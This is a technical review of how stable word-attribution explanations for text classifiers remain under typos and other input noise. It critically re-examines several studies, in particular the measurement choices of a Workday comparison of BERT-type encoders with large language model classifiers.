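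Exact ties can make explanations look more stable than they are. Suppose a classifier returns a probability of 1.00 whichever single word is missing. Leave-one-out then gives every word a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues break ties by taking the leftmost word, so the "top word" would be the first word in both versions of the message, and the pair would count as stable even though the explanation contains no information.

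Corsi and Urbano describe the same effect in search results, where a fixed rule puts tied documents in the same order in both lists and makes the lists look more similar than they are. Breaking ties at random adds noise, so they recommend a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over all possible orders of the tied items. For flip rates, the simplest safeguard is to report how many texts have a tie for first place or a top score close to zero.

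### How precise a flip rate is

A flip rate measured on a sample of *N* independent texts, with one noisy copy each, has an approximate 95% interval of

$$\text{FR}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{FR}\,(1-\text{FR})}{N}}$$

With 200 texts and a flip rate of 0.15, the margin of error is ±0.05. Halving it takes 800 texts, and reducing it to 0.02 takes about 1,225.

Making more noisy copies of the same texts helps much less. Some messages have one dominant word that survives almost any typo, while others have two words so close that nearly any edit swaps them. The copies of one message therefore tend to give the same result. If each text has *m* copies and the correlation between their results is *c*, the margin grows by a factor of

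$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\,c}$$

compared with *N* × *m* independent pairs. With 200 texts, 18 copies each and a flip rate of 0.15, the margin is 0.012 if *c* is 0, 0.029 if *c* is 0.3, and 0.049 if *c* is 1. In the last case the extra 3,400 copies add nothing.

Zhang and colleagues used this design, with 200 texts and 18 noise settings for each model and dataset. They report a flip rate of 0.590 for BERT on film reviews, with a 95% interval of 0.574 to 0.607. An interval of that width would be correct if all 3,600 pairs were independent. If all the copies of a text behaved alike, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.66. The true uncertainty lies between the two. They used the bootstrap, which recomputes the flip rate on thousands of random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw whole texts, with all 18 copies of each, to account for the correlation between copies of the same text.

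Testing many noisy copies of one text instead helps estimate how often noise changes the explanation of that particular text. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) made 100 noisy variants of each clinical example and calculated a lower bound on how often the output stayed the same. It calculated this separately for each example and did not treat the variants as independent patients. Even if none of 100 random copies changes the top word, the 95% lower bound on the chance that the word stays the same is only 97%.

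A comparison of two explainers is more precise when both explain the same texts. Suppose one explainer flips on 30 of 200 texts, the other flips on 20, and both flip on 15 of the same texts. The first then flips alone on 15 texts and the second alone on 5. The difference in flip rates is 0.05, and an interval based on these paired results runs from 0.01 to 0.09. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate samples would widen the interval to between −0.01 and 0.11, which includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

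## How far typos move explanations, placed at random and placed to do most harm

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that realistic noise, such as keyboard slips, has little effect on word attributions, but Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, report that misspellings substantially changed the explanation for 86% of their test sentences. Both experiments include RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients and film-review sentences from the same collection, so the model, method and data don't explain the difference. Most of it probably comes from where the typos were placed and how each group counted a change.

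### Seven kinds of noise at fixed rates

Marjanović and colleagues trained five classifiers. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are encoder models with 110 to 125 million parameters. GPT-2 and OPT are generative models of about 350 million parameters, to which the researchers added a classification layer. The test texts were 62 film-review sentences, 1,659 tweets labelled for sentiment and 1,142 posts from a hate-speech dataset, all in English. The researchers altered between 5% and 95% of the words, using one kind of noise at a time. This is what each kind does to the word "intelligent":

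| Noise | Result |
|---|---|
| Inserted character | "intDelligent" |
| Random replacement of one letter | "intellhgent" |
| Neighbouring key | "intelligegt" |
| Digits and symbols for letters | "1n7311193n7" |
| Synonym | "sound" |
| Mask | A placeholder for a hidden word |
| Unknown | A placeholder for a word outside the vocabulary |

They compared Integrated Gradients with three other explainers that use the model's gradients. InputXGradient multiplies each input number by its gradient. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. They left out LIME because its approximation error would have added variation that didn't come from the classifier.

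The paper measures stability as the Pearson correlation between the word scores of the clean text and those of the same text with noise in 5% of its words. It shows these correlations only in charts without printed values, so readers can rank the types of noise but can't tell exactly how large their effects are. Synonyms and neighbouring-key slips generally changed the explanations least, while digits substituted for letters and the two placeholders changed them most, though the pattern differed between models.

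| Model | Steadiest explainer | Noise that moved explanations most |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | Digits for letters |
| RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients | Unknown placeholder, digits for letters |
| ELECTRA | Integrated Gradients | Mask placeholder |
| GPT-2 | SmoothGrad | Unknown placeholder, digits for letters |
| OPT | Guided Backpropagation, then SmoothGrad | Digits for letters |

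The 5% level is realistic for keyboard slips. Each affected word gets one wrong letter, which comes to about one error per 100 characters, roughly what desktop typists leave in copying tasks. However, texts of fewer than 20 words stay unchanged at this level, so their correlation is 1, which raises the average. If half the sentences are that short and the rest average 0.70, the overall figure is 0.85. This especially affects the film-review sentences, many of which are very short.

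The ranking also partly reflects how much of the text each kind of noise altered. Writing "intelligent" with digits changes nine of its eleven letters, while a keyboard slip changes one, and the synonym program found no replacement for most words. The ranking is still useful for judging ordinary slips, which usually change only one letter in a word.

Marjanović and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients for smaller models and suggest that other gradient explainers are steadier as models grow. But their experiment can't separate size from design, because the three smaller models are encoders, which process text in both directions, and the two larger ones are generative models, which process it left to right. Either difference could explain why SmoothGrad did better on GPT-2 and OPT.

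SmoothGrad's stability on GPT-2 and OPT is also less impressive than it looks. When noise affected half the words instead of 5%, most explanations changed more, but SmoothGrad's stayed much the same on these two models. Even without noise, those explanations agreed poorly with the words that human annotators marked. They may have hardly changed simply because they are insensitive to the words.

Explanations were less stable on the hate-speech posts, where the models were 66% to 70% accurate, than on the two sentiment tasks, where every model was at least 91% accurate. Noise that lowered accuracy more tended to move the explanations more, so some of the movement probably comes from the classifier responding differently to the damaged text.

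The researchers also checked whether damaged words get high scores, since a reviewer's screen might then highlight "recieved" just because it is misspelled. They correlated each explanation with the positions of the damaged words and found only weak correlations, all below 0.3 in absolute value. No combination of model and explainer consistently gave the damaged words higher scores.

Which words were damaged had a larger effect. Noise on the words that human annotators had marked as important did the most harm to accuracy and plausibility. At the 5% noise level, placing noise by gradient did more harm than placing it randomly, but the difference had begun to shrink by 10%. The shrinking makes sense because one random typo in a 20-word text has a 5% chance of hitting the most important word, while noise in half the words has a 50% chance.

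### A typo in the highest-scored word

Atmakuri and colleagues placed misspellings where they were likely to matter most. They used Integrated Gradients to explain how a RoBERTa classifier with 94% accuracy labelled each of 872 film-review sentences. Their program replaced the highest-scored word with a recorded misspelling from the Birkbeck collection, or with a keyboard slip if the collection lacked the word. "Astounding" became "astoumding", and "scenes" became "seens". The program could change up to about 30% of the words. An edit succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the edit fell below a threshold.

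| Edit | Words it targeted | Success rate | Words changed, on average | Sentences with a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Highest-scored | 86.0% | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| Synonym | Chosen by the search | 67.1% | 1.6 | 5.6% |
| Inflection (a change of tense or number, for example) | Chosen by the search | 39.5% | 2.0 | 1.3% |
| Deletion | Lowest-scored | 32.1% | 3.0 | 5.0% |

The program misspelled the highest-scored words but deleted the lowest-scored ones, so these rates don't show that misspelling a word is more harmful than deleting it. Deleting an unimportant word should change the explanation very little, and when the program deleted only the lowest-scored word, it succeeded on just 7% of the sentences. The paper also mentions a threshold of 0.6 when discussing misspellings and 0.5 when discussing deletion, so the rates may not be based on the same definition of success.

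Some of the movement after misspellings follows directly from the design. Suppose the classifier no longer recognises the top word, so that its score drops to zero, and every other score stays the same. If *q* is the top word's share of the sum of squared scores, then

$$\cos(s,s')=\sqrt{1-q},\qquad q=\frac{s_{\text{top}}^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The similarity falls to 0.6 when *q* is 0.64, and to 0.4 when *q* is 0.84. A word such as "astounding" can easily dominate a short sentence that much, and then losing it is enough to count as a success. But most of the misspelt sentences had similarities around 0.4, and one word is unlikely to have held 84% of the squared total in most of them, so the scores of other words probably changed too. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest that the misspelt word's score spreads over the rest of the sentence.

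Averaging may have added to the effect. For the deletion test, they averaged the scores of a word's pieces. If they did the same when comparing explanations, that alone would have lowered the misspelt word's score, as in the "threatned" example.

The 86% says little about how often an ordinary typo would change an explanation. Take a 20-word message with one typo in a random word. Suppose the typo changes the explanation 86% of the time when it hits the top word, and 10% of the time otherwise (the second figure is invented). The overall rate is then

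$$\tfrac{1}{20}\times 0.86+\tfrac{19}{20}\times 0.10=0.14$$

So the explanation would change for about one message in seven, even though a typo in the top word nearly always changes it. Both papers' findings about typos can therefore be correct. It may be better to report one rate for typos in the top word and another for typos elsewhere. A bank could then estimate the overall rate from how often its customers misspell the top word.

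Automatic filters for test noise can misclassify a typo as a change of meaning. Atmakuri and colleagues used a sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, to check whether the meaning had changed. As the last column of the table shows, it flagged more sentences after misspellings than after deletions, although a reader can usually understand "astoumding" and can't recover three missing words. The encoder can make this error because, like any other language model, it has to split misspelt words into pieces.

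### LIME and SHAP after small changes to the text

The main published comparisons of LIME and SHAP test stability by changing whole words. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, used 305 documents of 50 to 150 words and three detectors of machine-written text. They also tested Anchor, which instead of scores gives a rule such as "if the text contains this word, the detector will usually answer 'machine'".

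A small language model replaced one randomly chosen token in each document, and the replacement could be longer than the original. Five such versions were made of each document, all with the same label as the original, and the explanations of the unchanged parts were compared. In a separate test, each unchanged document was explained five times. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

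| Explainer | After replacing one token | Repeated runs on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Anchor | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Random scores | −0.14 | −0.17 |

SHAP did best on average, but its agreement varied widely between the three detectors. Two are RoBERTa classifiers, which always give the same output for the same text. The study used Partition SHAP, which is also deterministic, so its repeated runs agreed perfectly on these two. The third, DetectGPT, uses random sampling, and agreement on it must have been only about 0.09 for the average to be 0.70. After the edits, SHAP's agreement was above 0.8 on both RoBERTa detectors, so it must have been below 0.2 on DetectGPT. The figure above 0.8 is the relevant one for someone with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier.

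LIME's explanations agreed more after an edit (0.39) than when nothing had changed (0.14). Replacing a word can't make an explainer more repeatable, so the two tests must differ in some other way, and subtracting one result from the other would not isolate the effect of the edit. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran LIME with only 1,000 samples on the RoBERTa detectors and 500 on DetectGPT, well below the default, to match SHAP's running time. Their comparison is fair for a fixed computing budget, but it doesn't show how stable LIME can be with more samples.

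Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, reached the opposite ranking. They tested six explainers on five encoder models and found LIME much more stable than SHAP. Their robustness score is the average absolute change in a word's score when the text changes, so lower is better. These are some of the results on film reviews:

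| Explainer | TinyBERT | BERT base | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.0020 | 0.0023 | 0.0073 |
| LIME | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0092 |
| SHAP | 0.0356 | 0.0387 | 0.2139 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3214 | 0.5431 | 0.9124 |

This score is hard to compare across explainers because they use different scales. Attention weights normally add up to 1 over a text, so in a 200-token review the average weight is 0.005, and a change of 0.0023 is nearly half of that. Multiplying all of an explainer's scores by ten would make it look ten times less stable without changing how it ranks the words, and an explainer that gave every word a score of zero would get a perfect result. Mersha and colleagues don't describe putting the scores on a common scale for this comparison, so the table is weak evidence that LIME is more stable than SHAP.

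The paper says its formula leaves out words that appear in only one version of the text, but the printed formula sets a missing word's new score to zero and counts its whole original score as a change. With typos, this would treat every misspelt word as deleted. The paper lists masking, synonyms and removal as its edits, so it doesn't test misspellings.

In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, the newest of the three papers, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied SHAP to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on film reviews. They made "paraphrases" by replacing words with dictionary synonyms with a probability of 20%. On test sentences, their Explanation Stability Score for BERT fell from 0.110 with the original texts to 0.095 with the paraphrases. They conclude that paraphrasing makes explanations less stable.

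But the score compares different texts with the same label, not a text with its own paraphrase. It is the cosine similarity between two texts' SHAP scores, averaged over many pairs. Two positive reviews can praise a film in entirely different words, so a low score is normal and doesn't mean that either explanation is unstable. The score can also miss a large change. Suppose two reviews of two words each both have SHAP scores of 0.5 and 0.1, and after paraphrasing both have 0.1 and 0.5. The cosine similarity between the reviews is 1 both before and after, even though the two SHAP scores in each review have swapped.

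| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The two original reviews | 1.00 |
| The two paraphrased reviews | 1.00 |
| Each review and its own paraphrase | 0.38 |

The Explanation Stability Score stays at 1 even though the top word has changed in both reviews. The published drop shows that the explanations of same-label reviews became slightly less alike.

Sampling error is also a concern, because Sakib and colleagues report using Kernel SHAP with 100 evaluations per text, and Yang and colleagues' repeated runs barely agreed at 200. The conclusions about individual models are doubtful too. Sakib and colleagues' paper calls DistilBERT's explanations more robust to paraphrasing, but on test sentences its score fell by 23%, from 0.0061 to 0.0047, compared with 14% for BERT and 10% for RoBERTa. DistilBERT's scores are too close to zero to safely conclude that its explanations are either more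 or less robust.

None of these three studies gave SHAP a misspelt word, so their results can't show whether SHAP is more stable than LIME under typos. A tester could fairly easily run the missing experiment by applying Partition SHAP to messages and their corrected versions, then adding up the token scores within each word. With a deterministic classifier, there would be no run-to-run variation to subtract, though a typo could still change how SHAP groups the tokens.

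### Word swaps chosen to move the explanation

Several studies search for the edit that changes the explanation most without changing the predicted label. The size of that change is a rough upper bound on the average effect of random edits of the same kind, so a search over synonyms doesn't bound the effect of typos.

In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched for word swaps that would disturb LIME and Integrated Gradients explanations on three BERT-type models. Changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the rank correlation with the original explanation by more than 20%. They used 500 samples for LIME, which Burger and colleagues criticised as too few. With so few samples, the search can pick a version of the text whose explanation differs partly by chance. This objection doesn't apply to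 Integrated Gradients.

Requiring only that the label stay the same is also a weak condition. In one of their examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The label stays negative, but its probability falls from 0.98 to 0.57. The classifier has nearly changed its decision, so a different explanation is unsurprising. After only the first swap, from "tedious" to "exasperating", the probability was still 0.97, so changes to the explanation at that stage are better evidence of instability.

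In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words with either random synonyms or synonyms chosen to disturb the explanation. They tested six model designs, five English datasets and three explainers: Integrated Gradients, plain gradients and attention weights. The chosen synonyms disturbed explanations more than the random ones in every combination. They plotted the correlation with the original explanation against the share of words replaced, up to 40%, and measured the area under the curve, which would be about 0.40 if the explanation never changed. For Integrated Gradients on an older recurrent network, the area was 0.01 with chosen synonyms and 0.14 with random ones.

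The random result is more useful for judging everyday rewording. An area of 0.14 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.35, so random synonyms also changed these explanations a great deal. But the average includes texts with up to 40% of their words replaced, which is much heavier than ordinary noise. In Burger and colleagues' film-review tests, by contrast, random replacements barely changed LIME's top words.

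Ivankay and colleagues also tested the two parts of their search separately. Choosing the best synonym for a random word worked almost as well as the full search, while giving the most sensitive word a random synonym was only slightly better than chance. If typos behave the same way, the choice of misspelling matters as well as the choice of word, and a tester should try several misspellings of each word. Atmakuri and colleagues' results don't show whether typos do behave this way, because the study deliberately placed misspellings on the top word.

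Some of the chosen synonyms change the meaning. In one news item about Romanians making a pitch to Rumsfeld, the search replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton". The label stayed "World", but the sentence was now about a different politician, so a change in the explanation was justified.

In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, the same research group (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) raised a related objection to its own method, pointing out that most such studies ignore how much the search has changed the text. They propose a version of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, *k*, which divides the change in the explanation by the distance between the two texts. For the sentence "press the delete key", the older search produced "newspaper the delete key", while a newer one that takes context into account produced "hit the delete key".

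| Edited sentence | Correlation with the original explanation | Similarity to the original text | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "newspaper the delete key" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| "hit the delete key" | −0.05 | 0.98 | 30 |

The second edit is much stronger evidence of instability, since a reader would barely notice it. But the ratio is only as accurate as the similarity rating. In another example, the newer search changed "peek at the week: ben vs. the streak" to "peek at the playoffs: ben vs. the steelers". The sentence encoder rated the two texts 0.97 similar, although the headline now names a different opponent. With typos, the encoder can instead underrate similarity, as it did in Atmakuri and colleagues' sentences. If it exaggerates the distance between "received" and "recieved", *k* is too low and the explainer looks more stable than it is. Counting the edited characters is safer for typos.

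### Older models and newer tests

The results from before 2025 come from models that were small even then. The generative ones, GPT-2 and OPT, have about 350 million parameters, so their results are no guide to current LLM classifiers. The results for BERT and RoBERTa are less dated, because researchers still used encoder classifiers in stability tests in 2025 and 2026. Mersha and colleagues tested larger encoders, up to DeBERTa-xlarge, but not with typos.

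Zhang and colleagues' 2026 tests do include typos, on both BERT and much larger generative models. They scored words by leave-one-out, so their results don't show how typos affect SHAP explanations either. Their flip rate of 47.5% for BERT seems to contradict the small effect of keyboard slips that Marjanović and colleagues reported. Part of the difference comes from the amount of noise, since even Zhang and colleagues' mildest typo setting damages more than four times as many words as the 5% level. The 47.5% rate also covers deleted and shuffled words.

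The measures also differ. A pair of explanations can count as a flip even when their correlation is close to 1, as in the online shop's complaint. Neither experiment measured how often the top word changes when typos are as frequent as in ordinary typing, with one or two in a 20-word message.

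## Whether large language models give steadier explanations than BERT-type classifiers

The most direct comparison comes from Workday, where Zhang and colleagues found that noise changed the top-scored word in 47% of cases with BERT-type classifiers and 12.5% with LLM classifiers. They recommend large models to organisations that face audits. Workday lists the paper as an oral presentation in the top 4% at the industry track of ACL, a leading language-technology conference. But several of the published figures are hard to reconcile unless part of the gap comes from how the study counted changes.

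### The Workday comparison

The six classifiers were BERT (110 million parameters), RoBERTa (125 million), Qwen 2.5 (7 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion). Each labelled 200 texts from each of three English datasets: film-review sentences (SST-2), news items in four topics (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB). Zhang and colleagues altered every text with six kinds of noise at three severities, making 18 noisy copies per text and 64,800 cases across the six classifiers. One kind of noise, back-translation, has no severity setting, so 7,200 of the cases are repeats if the translation software always gives the same output.

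All six classifiers received the same noisy copies, and leave-one-out scored the words. The first five columns of figures are flip rates.

| Classifier | Review sentences | News | Full reviews | Average | Average, label unchanged | Top-5 overlap | Labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 | 99.2% |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 | 100.0% |
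| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 | 96.1% |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 | 96.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 | 96.8% |
| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 | 98.5% |

Excluding texts whose label changed barely affects the gap, which also appears in the overlap of the top five words. The encoders kept their labels more often than the LLMs, but the encoders' top words changed about four times as often. Zhang and colleagues call this an "Inconsistency Paradox".

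The averages hide very large differences between kinds of noise:

| Noise | Encoders | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffled words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Typos (swapped or deleted letters) | about 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

The paper doesn't report flip rates for typos, so the table's figures were calculated by removing the other kinds of noise from the overall averages. This gives 0.14 for the LLMs. The paper does report that their typo flip rate was 72% to 74% lower than the encoders', which would make it about 0.17. Either way, typos changed the encoders' top word more than half the time, though these were heavy typos, affecting 5% to 20% of characters.

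Zhang and colleagues also compared leave-one-out with LIME, using BERT on 180 review-sentence cases. LIME had a flip rate of 0.744 and a top-5 overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.589 and 0.549 for leave-one-out. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder architecture and not from the explainer. The comparison can't support that conclusion because it includes no LLM. It also has no repeated LIME runs on unchanged text, so some or all of LIME's extra flips could be run-to-run variation.

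### The classifier whose label never changed

To within rounding, RoBERTa kept the same label in all 10,800 cases across the three datasets, and BERT did so on the review sentences. Some of these texts had lost a fifth of their letters or words.

Other experiments make the published figure of 1.000 hard to believe for a working classifier. *Adv-BERT* found that one randomly placed typo per film-review sentence lowered BERT's accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, so at least 6.8% of the predicted labels must have changed. Zhang and colleagues used heavier typos in 1,200 of BERT's 3,600 review-sentence cases. At the *Adv-BERT* rate, about 80 labels should have changed, but a figure of 1.000 allows for at most one.

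A classifier that gives every text the same label would produce this result. It is easy to create one by loading the standard BERT or RoBERTa from Hugging Face, a repository of models, without fine-tuning it, which leaves the classification layer with random weights. On a two-label task, the model might give nearly every text a probability of around 0.52 for the same label, and deleting a word would shift that figure only slightly and more or less arbitrarily. The top-scored word would mean little, and almost any typo could change which word scored highest. An untrained layer would therefore explain both the constant labels and the high flip rates.

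This is only a possibility. Zhang and colleagues list the encoders as "BERT-base" and "RoBERTa-base" from Hugging Face, but they don't report accuracy for any of the six classifiers, describe how they trained the encoders, or link to any code. They say that encoders met accuracy thresholds in Workday's own HR and compliance work, but that is a different application. Accuracy on the three benchmarks would settle the question, since a classifier that always gives the same answer gets about half the film reviews right.

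### Positions counted as words

The study's formula compares the top word's position before and after the text changes, so deleting any word before it counts as a flip even when the top word stays the same.

It is possible to work out how often this would happen to a perfectly stable explainer. Suppose the top word is equally likely to be anywhere in a text of *n* words, and the noise deletes *k* words at random. The top word keeps its position only if it survives and no earlier word disappears, so the flip rate is

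$$1-\frac{n-k}{n\,(k+1)}$$

The table uses lengths of 20, 40 and 230 words, which are roughly typical of the three datasets.

| Words in the text | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 40 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 230 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The average is 0.82, and the encoders' published rate for deleted words is 0.834, so counting positions could account for nearly all of the published rate. It would also help explain why the encoders' flip rates are highest on full reviews, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to attention spreading importance over more words. Deleting letters can have the same effect as deleting a word if the program removes a space and merges two words. The paper mentions "validity constraints" on these edits but doesn't say whether they protect spaces.

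The program might have compared words differently from how the formula suggests, but it can't have compared their spellings. Typos damage about 43% of words on average across the study's three severities, and a third of the cases contain typos. Comparing spellings would give even a perfect explainer an overall flip rate of about 0.145, but Llama 70B's rate is 0.083. The remaining possibilities are that the program compared words by position or used an alignment step that the paper doesn't describe.

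The low rates for synonyms and back-translation are also hard to explain. Translating a 230-word review into German and back will almost certainly add or remove a word somewhere before the top word. If the program compared positions, most of these reviews should count as flips, but the encoders' rate is about 3%. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that these edits preserve the meaning. That doesn't explain the low rate if the program compared positions, and if it compared aligned words, it is still surprising that rewording a whole text so rarely replaced or demoted the top word.

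A simpler explanation is that many of the "noisy" copies were identical to the originals, so those pairs would never flip. Translation programs can fail on an input, in which case a script may keep the original text. A synonym program may find few suitable words, as happened in Marjanović and colleagues' experiment. The share of copies that differ from their originals would show whether this happened. Without synonyms and back-translation, the average flip rates rise to 0.69 for the encoders and 0.18 for the LLMs, so the ratio between the two hardly changes.

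### Empty explanations that look stable

Comparing words by position should have raised the LLMs' flip rates too, since they received the same texts. On news items, this method would give even a perfectly stable explainer a flip rate of about 0.80 when words are deleted, which alone would bring the average over all six kinds of noise to 0.13. Llama 70B's average on news is 0.031. If the program did compare positions, Llama's top word must nearly always have been at or near the start of the text.

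The study breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, so when every word scores zero, it picks the first word in both versions of the text. Zhang and colleagues introduced this rule to keep arbitrary ordering from inflating instability, but it can hide instability instead.

LLM classifiers are prone to scores near zero because their probabilities are often extreme. With two labels, the probability depends on the gap *g* between the model's raw scores for them:

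$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

In the invented example below, deleting a word narrows the gap by 2 in both classifiers.

| Classifier | Gap, full text | Gap, word deleted | Probability, full text | Probability, word deleted | Word's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately confident | 4 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Extremely confident | 14 | 12 | 0.9999992 | 0.9999939 | 0.000005 |

The word matters equally to both, but its score is about 20,000 times smaller in the second. A computer can still rank 0.000005 above 0.000003, so small scores tie exactly only when something else causes it, such as rounding the probabilities to four decimal places.

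The software may also have created them. Zhang and colleagues ran the LLMs through Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, Ollama returns at most the 20 most likely next tokens, and by default only the one the model generated. If the list contains "positive" but not "negative", dividing by the total for the labels found, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives "positive" a probability of exactly 1. If the same happens for every shortened text, every word scores exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many tokens they requested or how they handled missing labels.

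If the program compared positions, a share *f* of the LLM explanations were complete ties, and the rest were perfectly stable with top words anywhere in the text, the flip rate for deleted words would be 0.82(1 − *f*). This matches the published 0.198 when *f* is 0.76, so by this rough estimate about three-quarters of the LLM explanations would contain no information. The estimate would be lower if top words tended to come early for some other reason, and higher if the untied explanations were actually unstable.

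If the program did align words, the LLM results look better but still odd. Deleting 5% to 20% of the words at random removes the top word in about 12% of cases, which accounts for 0.02 of Llama 70B's average flip rate of 0.031 on news. The other five kinds of noise then average about 0.014, even though two of them misspell up to two-thirds of the words. A model could be that steady, but ties seem at least as likely an explanation.

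Zhang and colleagues recognise that "peaked" confidence could make explanations look stable, and they test for this by leaving out texts whose label changed. This filter can't detect the problem, because texts with a probability near 1 are the least likely to change label. The filter therefore keeps nearly all of them and slightly increases their share. Measuring top-5 overlap doesn't help either, because when every word scores zero, the leftmost rule also fills the top five with the first five words.

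### Size, design and cost

Even with perfect measurements, the study couldn't show why the LLMs were steadier. The smallest LLM has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa. The two groups also differ in how they process text and in how they were made into classifiers, since the LLMs were only given a prompt. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Zhang and colleagues state the finding without a limit on model size. A July 2026 revision restricts it to "the model sizes we evaluate". They concede in the limitations section that separating the effects of architecture and scale would require smaller LLMs or larger encoders.

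Comparing the LLMs with one another avoids some of these problems. Llama 70B gave steadier explanations than Llama 8B on all three datasets, and the two share a tokenizer and a family of training methods. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered the flip rate on news from 0.127 to 0.051, but only from 0.148 to 0.146 on review sentences and from 0.168 to 0.159 on full reviews. With 200 texts, the two smaller differences could easily be chance. The Llama result is also open to doubt, because if the larger model is more confident, it would also have more scores near zero.

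There are good reasons to expect large language models to give somewhat steadier explanations. They often recover misspelt words from their subword pieces, and typos barely changed the Qwen models' scores on the sentence-relation task in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A classifier that still recognises "threatned" should be less likely to rely on another word instead. It is unknown how much of the gap in stability this explains.

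Zhang and colleagues turn their results into three tiers:

| Tier | Flip rate | Cost relative to BERT | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter LLM | 0.083 | 636 | Audits and compliance |
| 7- to 8-billion-parameter LLM | 0.149 | 64 | Customer-facing systems |
| Encoder | 0.470 | 1 | Real-time information only |

The cost figures are ratios of model size (70 billion / 110 million = 636, and 7 billion / 110 million = 64). The paper's formula also includes the number of leave-one-out queries, but this cancels out because every model needs the same number for the same text. Actual costs depend on the hardware, the number of texts processed at once and the length of the prompt, which an LLM has to read again for every deleted word. A bank should measure these costs itself before it budgets for a larger model.

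Choosing a tier is also premature. If the encoders were untrained, the flip rate of 0.470 is not evidence about the fine-tuned classifiers that companies use. A bank with a working BERT classifier would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own messages than from this table.

### What would settle the question

If Zhang and colleagues kept the word scores for their 64,800 cases, they could answer part of this question by recounting the flips, without running any model again. They would need to report how many explanations had a tie for first place, how far the top word led the second, and how many flips remain after matching each word with its original. If they also published the noisy texts, readers could count how many copies were unchanged.

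The rest needs a new experiment:

1. Fine-tune the encoders on each dataset, and report their accuracy and how often they predict each label.
2. Match the models in size. Qwen 2.5 has a version with half a billion parameters, which is close to large encoders such as DeBERTa-xlarge. Give both the same kind of classification layer and the same training examples, so that the main remaining differences are the design and the original training.
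3. Have the noise program record where each word came from. Report texts that lost their top word separately.
4. Score words by the change in log-odds, log(*P*/(1 − *P*)), as well as by the change in probability. In the example with gaps of 4 and 14, the word then scores 2 in both classifiers. This requires the probabilities of all the labels at full precision.
5. Include typos at the rate people leave them, one or two in a 20-word message.

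A chance baseline would also help. *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing whether explanations are faithful, tests whether the words an explainer picks affect the model more than randomly chosen words given the same treatment. Deleting words produces unnatural text that can upset any prediction, and the comparison with random words shows how much of the effect comes from that alone. Across seven LLMs, *ICE* found that faithfulness results changed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how words were removed. In a third of the configurations, the explainer's words did worse than random ones.

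*ICE* doesn't add typos, so it can't show whether LLM explanations are stable under them. Its results still give reason for caution about using leave-one-out, which relies on deletion alone, on LLMs. Getting the same top word each time is of little use if a random word would have mattered more to the prediction. Workday's *Are AI Explanations Dependable?* comes closer to testing noise, since it adds stray clicks to the user activity on which a recommendation is based. But it examines explanations that four models wrote in ordinary language, not word scores.

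### Which models still reveal label probabilities

Leave-one-out needs the probability of a label, and several of the best-known commercial models no longer provide it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so those three remain candidates for the test.

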